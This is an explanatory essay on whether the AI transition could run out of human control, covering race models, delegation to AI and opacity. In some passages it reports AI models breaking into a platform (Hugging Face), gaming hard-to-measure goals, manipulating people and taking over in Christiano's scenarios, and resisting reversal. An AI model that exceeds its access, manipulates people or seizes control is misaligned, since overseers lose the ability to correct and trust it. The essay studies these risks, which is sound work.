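# Could the AI transition run out of human control? The arguments from competition, rapid growth and opacity

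## What it means to say that no one controls the AI transition

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over most of the work and decision-making that people do now. Some researchers argue that it could follow a course that no person, company or government chooses, and several heads of AI companies have voiced parts of the same argument. The argument is that competition makes it hard for anyone to stop, AI speeds up the development of better AI, and nobody understands the resulting systems well enough to direct them. On this view, people could lose control of the overall process of building and adopting AI even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

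Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, reports a scenario that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in July 2026. A chief executive announces that the company will release nothing more until it knows how to keep its systems under control. The company goes out of business, the investors fire the executive, and no good comes of it. Russell added that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had both said that year that they wanted to stop if everyone else stopped too. In print, however, Amodei (2026) calls only for slower improvement. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* warns that a company which simply declines to build leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

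### How developers make AI models, and who the developers are

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but nobody writes the rules inside a modern AI model. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set at random, and feeds it text with the next word withheld. A program measures how far the network's prediction is from the real word, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage, called pretraining, covers trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must run, and the same kind of adjustment reinforces whatever led to success.

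The developer picks the data, the targets and the size of the network, and training then sets the numbers inside it through repeated adjustments. The resulting system often works very well, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it behaves as it does. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compiled in 2024, includes such "black boxes" as a danger in their own right.

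Scaling means using the same training method with a larger model (one with more adjustable numbers), more data and, above all, more computation ("compute"). Developers have found that performance on the training task improves fairly smoothly as these grow, so a company can build a more capable model by spending more money, without first having a new idea. But developers can't tell from this trend which new abilities will appear at which size.

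Scaling also keeps the field small, because few organisations can pay for it. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. In November 2026 three American companies led. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) lists their newest models: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Astra matched Fable on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said the American leaders were usually no more than a few months apart, and usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

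### A test for steering

An actor steers a process if a different decision by that actor would change the course of the process in roughly the way the actor intended.

People are obviously making decisions, since somebody signs every order for chips, but that is not enough to pass the test. Drivers in a traffic jam also decide where to go, though none of them chose to cause the jam. Having a large effect is not enough either. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", claiming that organisations end up bringing advanced AI about faster whatever goal they started with. If that is right, a founder who set out to make AI safer could have a large enough effect to pass the first part of the test easily and still fail the second.

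A leading developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier of AI capability by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it leads by a time *L* and pauses for a time *d* while the rival carries on as before, the frontier reaches each new level of capability later by *d* or *L*, whichever is shorter.

**A company.** In November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend). Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic clearly steers its own models, but it has much less influence over the frontier. OpenAI is almost level with it, so *L* is close to zero, and so is the delay to the frontier. This calculation leaves out persuasion, though, and rivals do react. Alberto's *The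 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that after Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company too.

Some critics think this excuses the executives too easily. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that nobody voted to build machines that replace people, and that Amodei, perhaps more than anyone, "has made that decision for the rest of us". This objection to the decision's legitimacy holds whatever the test shows. But it would show that an executive steers the transition only if the race would look quite different without him, which is doubtful when three companies are within months of each other.

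The United States government could bind all three leaders at once. Its *L* is the distance to China, so on Amodei's estimate an American halt that nobody else joined would delay the frontier by up to a year. The delay might be longer if Chinese developers rely on American models, as Amodei's call for measures against unauthorised copying suggests. Governments can also influence AI development without ordering a halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others.

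President Trump rejected a slowdown that September, on the ground that whoever wins AI wins. His refusal doesn't show that the US government lacks control, because the test is what a different decision would do, and a government that chooses not to slow AI down may still be able to. A better reason to doubt its control is that political institutions may act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

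If the United States and China decided together, no developer in a third country would be close enough behind to take over soon, so they would meet the first part of the test more clearly than any other actor. Whether the change went in the intended direction would depend on whether each side could check the other. But a group of states can act together only if its members first agree to. Alberto reports both Trump's refusal and the response of the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

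The claim that "no one controls the AI transition" is therefore defensible if it means that the actors able to decide quickly have little influence over its course, while those with much more influence have trouble deciding or do not want to change it. The stronger claim, that nobody could control the transition whatever they decided, fails the test.

It also matters whether the claim is about powerful AI arriving at all or about how it arrives. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Ten months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The two statements are compatible if nobody can decide whether powerful AI arrives but many people can affect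 how it does. A reader can therefore accept that its arrival is inevitable without accepting that the transition is out of control.

### One system or the whole process, sudden or gradual

In most of the literature, "loss of control" means something narrower. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) collects the main definitions. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, defines it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, grades such events by severity. A "deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences, a "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

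These definitions describe AI systems that escape their operators' control. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. If OpenAI had switched the model off within a minute, it would have regained control of the system, but the competition among developers would have continued as before. It is also possible that every model could obey its developer perfectly while developers used these models to build stronger ones faster than anyone wanted.

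The two kinds of loss reinforce each other, since a developer in a hurry takes less care over each system. The distinction between them is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a property of both the model and the wider setting in which it operates. Operators who find an AI agent useful check its work less closely, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

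*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a second distinction, based on timing, between two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal of its own. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but whose combined effect may be irreversible. She illustrates it with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment make one another worse, though society could survive any one of them alone.

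The argument that no one steers fits the accumulative route better, because that route requires no malicious actor and has no single moment when someone could intervene. The fit is imperfect because Kasirzadeh's route still ends in a collapse, whereas people might lose their say in a world that kept working smoothly. Researchers call that outcome gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a takeover.

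### Who has made the argument

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a way this could happen. He started from a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

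Good's first sentence says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in the passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he says it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good described the feedback and a control problem for one machine, but that passage doesn't discuss competition.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, added competition to the argument. It described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control. That sentence covers competition, growth and opacity, but it does not include Good's claim that the growth feeds itself. The letter called on all AI companies to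 publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act.

The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom". The failure fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because executives who thought the danger remote would have ignored the letter even without a race.

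The AI Impacts list of 2024 separates the strands that the letter had run together. It has separate entries for speed, black boxes and "multi-agent dynamics", the tendency of competition to produce results that none of the competitors wants. Each entry comes with objections. One objection to the multi-agent argument is that nobody knows whether AI will make competition in general fiercer or milder. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a snapshot of the list, names Robin Hanson as having discussed the multi-agent argument favourably as early as 2001. AI Impacts also warns that the entries often share evidence and scenarios, so a reader should not add them up as though they were independent.

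In 2026, Russell described a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens. He also described an earlier point, much harder to notice, when the time left until that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of controlling such systems. Russell says most of the people he talks to believe this earlier point has already passed. According to the headline on Gardels's article, AI has entered the transition itself, but Russell, as quoted, places it in the future.

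His comparison is useful because it shows what could help. Research could shorten the second time, and pacing (deliberately limiting the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) could lengthen the first. But the comparison is weak evidence, because nobody has measured either time and the people one researcher talks to are not a representative sample.

### The argument in six steps

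These strands combine into one argument:

1. Competition makes stopping costly. Whoever stops alone loses ground to the rest.
2. AI progress feeds on itself. Better AI helps to build better AI, and the revenue pays for more.
3. Events outrun decisions. Companies, legislatures and treaties need time that rapid change does not leave them.
4. Opacity prevents aiming. Without an explanation, in terms people can check, of how a trained model produces its behaviour, developers cannot reliably give it the aims they want.
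5. So competition selects the outcome and nobody chooses it. Whatever wins spreads, whether or not anyone wanted it.
6. Outcomes that nobody chose are likely to be bad for people.

The next two sections test the first premise by examining why a race leads each developer to take more risk and how competition shifts decisions to AI systems. The three sections after that cover the feedback in AI progress and revenue, the speed of events, and opacity. Three more sections cover the fifth step: how the mechanisms reinforce one another, whether societies have held back other technologies, and what the attempts to slow AI in 2026 achieved. The section on the sixth step covers whether a process that no one steers must end badly.

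The sixth step needs support, because a person could accept the first five without accepting the sixth. The English language, for example, also developed without anyone choosing it. The entries about loss of control on the AI Impacts list include a version of the sixth step as a premise, but none of the objections printed beside them addresses it.

The first four premises can be true or false separately. If AI progress accelerated itself only weakly, competition could still spread systems that nobody wanted, just more slowly. If the developers could all stop at once, they would have time to study their models, and speed and opacity would be less pressing problems. The argument therefore depends most on the first premise, which rests on the claim that a developer who can see the danger still has an incentive to continue.

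## How a race leads each developer to take more risk

A race here means a contest in which each developer gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care. A developer in a race can gain by hurrying even if it fears a disaster and knows that its haste makes one more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand to show how this can happen.

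### The model, step by step

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems come too late.

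Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that no team is reckless or misinformed about the danger.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*, and its payoff is then just under *s* − *D*, its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). So it leaves the leader alone as long as

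*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The most safety the leader can maintain is therefore *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and justify it in one line.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.4 instead, the second team could cut its own to just under 0.3 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.3. Standing aside would bring it only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.2, the second team gains nothing by overtaking, since overtaking and standing aside are both worth 0.1. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose full safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

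In the first case, both teams do much worse than if both had taken full precautions. The same team would still have won, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.2, and the other would have got 0.5 instead of 0.1. But if the leader takes full precautions, the second team can win at a safety level of almost 0.9, which it prefers to losing with a payoff of 0.5. The leader therefore can't rely on both teams taking full precautions.

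Capability and safety have the same unit in this model, so the formula also works in months. If full precautions would take a developer twelve months and its lead is three, then *D* is 0.25, and at an enmity of 0.5 it can maintain half of full safety. Nobody has measured how long full precautions would take, and enmity has no natural unit, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the risk of the actual race.

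### More teams, more information, and falling behind

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
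| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they make a close finish more likely. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, extra teams can lower the risk, because weak teams are the ones that gamble and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more companies also shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

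Surprisingly, knowing more about the race can lead a team to take more risk. Teams that don't know where anyone stands set their precautions for an average race, but a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

This second finding depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model a race that the better performer wins only with some probability. States that learn their rivals' capabilities then compete less if the gap is wide, but cut safety sharply if it is narrow. On balance, the race is less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the outcome, of which the 2013 model is the extreme case.

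A race may be more dangerous when one side is slightly behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a state that is far behind or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up, but a bitter rival that is close enough to have a chance of winning takes the risk of using the technology early.

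People in a laboratory behaved in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a risk of disaster that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who had fallen behind chose it more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. But each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment gives evidence about the fear of losing but does not test whether people hold back when a disaster would hit everyone.

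### Why better safety techniques may help less than expected

In the 2013 model, a race is safer when precautions slow developers down less. If full safety slowed them half as much, a lead of 0.1 would have the effect of a lead of 0.2 and allow twice as much safety. But a new technique might instead make a system less dangerous at any given level of performance, and developers can use that gain to go faster.

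Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues built a model of this trade-off, which anyone can explore through the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). Modeling Cooperation, the group that programmed the app, explains the mechanism in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at each level of performance, so improving performance further now adds less risk, and a developer that wants to beat its rivals does so. Researchers call this risk compensation, and drivers do the same when they speed up because they wear seat belts. Competition makes the effect stronger and can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

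Developers already building the most capable system they can are unable to use a safety gain to get more performance, so every safety gain lowers the risk. Oddly, a modest breakthrough therefore helps most when developers are careless. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation calls that highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. This leaves the moderate claim that competition offsets part of the benefit of safety research.

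Safety research can also make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed from day to day while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when capabilities get ahead of safety. Faster safety research favours restraint because companies that keep to the safe pace can then increase their profits faster. But mutual racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies could, because each company races if the other does.

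### How large the real leads are, and what companies have conceded

Amodei's estimates put the American leaders a few months apart and China up to a year behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its composite index. The best open-weight model, according to its Chinese maker Xiaomi, scored 46.3, SiliconANGLE reported that month. Index points do not convert directly into months. Because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, the open-weight gap and the Chinese gap overlap.

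Suppose again that full precautions took twelve months, and set enmity at its maximum of 1. A company one month ahead of its nearest rival could take a twelfth of them before losing its lead. The three leading American companies, acting together and nine months ahead of China, could take three quarters. Precautions that would make one company fall behind its rivals can still leave the country ahead if all its companies take them, which is a reason for companies to ask a government to bind them all.

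Few research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) could pay for frontier training, so the risk in the near term depends mostly on a handful of developers. Many more are trying to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, and it warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

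Anthropic, the company that had most emphasised its caution, made the clearest concession to competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties more capable models to stronger safeguards, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is very nearly the same as *D* in the model. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

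These changes are good evidence that competition affects what careful developers are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what they do, because a company can drop a pledge and keep the safeguard. Anthropic still chose to delay its next model that November, even though OpenAI was almost level with it.

Investors are another source of pressure, according to *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the two companies' chief executives called for slower development. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. The race models do not include shareholders, but a developer would have to answer to them even if it had no close rival.

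Experts consider competition a serious risk, but one that countermeasures could reduce. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition within five years at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at between 5% and 10% if practical countermeasures were in place. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these percentages are not estimates of human extinction.

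### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If each developer would stop as long as the others did, a trustworthy promise might be enough to end the race. Whether it would be enough depends on which of two games they are playing. Each number in the table below is what one player gets, and higher is better. The stag hunt numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma.

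| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. A player who races gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Being certain that the rival will hold back therefore gives a player no more reason to hold back too. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty for racing or the loss of future cooperation. The second team in the worked example faced this kind of temptation, because full safety by the leader made cutting corners more attractive.

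The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Holding back is best if the rival holds back (a payoff of 10 against 2), and racing is best if the rival races (1 against 0), so both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. Two players who would much rather cooperate can still end up racing because each expects the other to. If each becomes confident enough that the other will hold back, the race ends without the need for any penalty.

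Which of the two games developers face depends on how large the danger is compared with the prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that keep developing until they decide to stop for good. Continuing raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that ends the profits of both. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, a company that counts only its own profits continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is higher than the gain, it wants to stop if its rival stops too.

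Their paper recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Taken at face value, these are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to stop, and has every reason to say so in the hope that the others stop first. Martin says the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", yet the remedy he describes, some assurance that the other player would not take advantage, is the one that works in a stag hunt.

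Assurance also depends on each company being able to see what its rival is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, it can be stable for both to keep racing forever, and disaster is then certain. If each company thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Secrecy causes a similar problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a company that can hide its internal models for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

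This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, which can tempt a team to cut corners. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop. But even this knowledge has a drawback at moderate levels of trust, because each company may wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

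Ending the race would not make developers as careful as the public might want. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a company with no rivals continues development until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain, and it ignores everyone else's losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the effect of competition from the effects of impatience and of harm to others, and only the effect of competition disappears when there are no rivals.

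In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out which game governments face at each level of danger. They assume that racing towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two evenly matched states fear each other more than the catastrophe, both race. If they fear the catastrophe more, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to stop only if the other does. If they fear it more still, each stops whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. These results depend on how governments perceive the danger, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a mutual halt looks limited for now. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which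 campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Is the race self-defeating, or partly imagined?

The usual case for an American race to superintelligence is that whoever builds it first would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If the advantage were decisive, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. An advantage that large would probably require a jump in capability so fast that methods of control could not keep up. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over the democracy the race was meant to protect.

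Yet one of their own examples shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. The argument against racing succeeds only if American restraint, together with a way to check on China, would lower the 20% risk. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so on their view America's own policy creates part of that risk.

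The self-defeat argument is weaker when applied to companies. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, claims that AGI will absorb power instead of granting it, which would make the prize worthless to whoever wins it. But he also describes a commercial prize, a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which a company can pursue without seeking military dominance. He notes that each participant believes it will be the best steward of the power. Developers who are sure they can keep control will not see the race as self-defeating, and they are the most likely to race hard.

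Katja Grace, who helped compile the AI Impacts list of arguments, questions whether "race" is the right word. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023), she compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. If anyone sprints, the ice may break under everybody, so even a selfish person can do best by walking carefully. Someone can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one might be the AI. In her view, people are racing partly because they have told each other that they are in a race.

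The evidence on whether governments are racing is mixed. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. That fits Grace's view. But a commission that advises Congress had just recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Perry World House and RAND judged in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the race was likely to intensify. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this is a company's plan rather than a national programme.

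An imagined race can still be dangerous. In a stag hunt, believing that the other side is racing is reason enough to race, and each side's preparations then confirm the other's fear. Because such a race rests on belief, good information could end it, which makes Grace's argument more hopeful than the standard one. The argument applies best to governments whose aims are uncertain. It applies less well to companies, which watch each other release new models every few weeks and can lose customers by falling behind, even if nobody is racing for superintelligence.

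## How competition hands decisions to AI systems

Most organisations that use AI do not build it, and few care who reaches superintelligence first. But once an AI system can do part of their work faster or more cheaply, competition puts them under much the same pressure as the developers. A firm, an army or a government may then hand AI systems decisions it would have preferred to keep, because its rivals have already done the same.

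### How delegation spreads

Delegation usually begins with a task that a person still checks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes how a company could remove the checks to save money after months in which nobody has needed to correct the AI. The company could then give vaguer instructions, such as asking for a new campaign based on past successes instead of describing each advertisement in detail. To carry out such an open-ended task, the system may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire.

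Companies that delegate decisions to AI take business from those that don't, which then copy them or shrink. Human skill then declines, sometimes before the AI is good enough to replace it, because workers and employers have little reason to pay for training in a task they expect AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Fewer people can then do the work, which gives companies another reason to automate it.

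By that stage, going back is hard. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people delegate their work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people could not undo this because almost everyone doing anything in the world, meaning the AI workers, would be against it. Reversal can be hard even if no AI system resists, because the employees who knew the job have left, and customers and suppliers have got used to dealing with machines.

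Governments have similar reasons to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues mention military and economic competition between states, and the lower cost of automated administration. They add that AI officials, if the state can control them, do not build up their own power or defy orders out of conviction. That last reason doesn't depend on competition, because a ruler with no foreign rivals might still prefer a police force that always obeys.

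Organisations already delegate many tasks to AI. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that they are rapidly deploying AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. But a person who has Claude write a program can still decide what the program is for, so this figure doesn't measure how many decisions people have given up.

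### A worked example: prices and contracts

Suppose several distributors of building materials each sign thousands of small contracts a year. An AI system sets the price and drafts each contract, which brings in $500. An employee checks it, at a cost of $40. Without the check, one contract in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $5,000, or $50 per contract on average. The check is worth its cost, because a contract earns $460 with it and $450 without it.

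However, the check takes a day, and some customers buy from whoever answers first. Suppose a firm loses a tenth of its contracts if it checks while its rivals do not, and gains a tenth if it stops checking while they continue. The table shows the firm's profit divided by the number of contracts it had at the start.

| | This firm checks | This firm lets the AI sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals check | $460 | $495 |
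| Rivals let the AI sign | $414 | $450 |

Each firm earns more by letting the AI sign contracts unchecked, whatever its rivals do. All the firms therefore stop checking, and each ends up $10 per contract worse off than if they had all continued. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that developers may face. It arises even though every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. The system might warn the board that unchecked contracts are a mistake, and the board might agree but still tell it to carry on.

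Now suppose that, some years later, the contracts have become more complicated and mistakes cost an average of $100 per contract. A firm that still had its checkers would use them again, even if no rival did, because it would earn $414 instead of $400. But these firms let their checkers go. If hiring and training new ones raises the cost of a check to $80, a firm that resumes checking when its rivals don't earns only $378. It therefore carries on without checks, although it would never have dropped them if mistakes had been this expensive from the start.

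These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If each mistake cost $20,000, or if customers were happy to wait a day, the firms would keep their checks. Delegation spreads most easily where speed wins customers and where mistakes are rare or harm someone else. A law requiring a human signature on every contract would also solve the original problem and leave every firm better off. In an industry that competes across borders, the law would have to cover foreign firms too.

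### When the goal is hard to measure

The distributors at least knew what they wanted and could count their mistakes. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) deals with goals that nobody can measure directly. Training adjusts a system by trial and error towards a higher score, so it works best on things that someone can score. A police force can count reported crimes, but the public wants less crime. The number of reported crimes falls when the police prevent crimes, but also when victims stop reporting them. Training a system to lower that number rewards both equally.

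People can correct a bad measure as long as they notice it is bad. In Christiano's story they gradually lose that ability, because human reasoning cannot compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error. People still hold positions of power, but their decisions have less and less effect. He calls this "going out with a whimper". He concedes that in the short term it would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

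In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media that maximises clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that he was describing the most likely kind of failure, and that on balance he expected people to avoid catastrophe. He had also granted that the slow part might be brief, with an outright AI takeover perhaps a year or so later.

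Shulman's objection is strong if people can tell that something has gone wrong, because they could then use AI to help fix it. It is weaker in the situation Christiano had in mind, where everything people can check still looks fine. Christiano's later lectures, given in November 2026 and published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, concentrated instead on a takeover by AI systems. He put the chance of one at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

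### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

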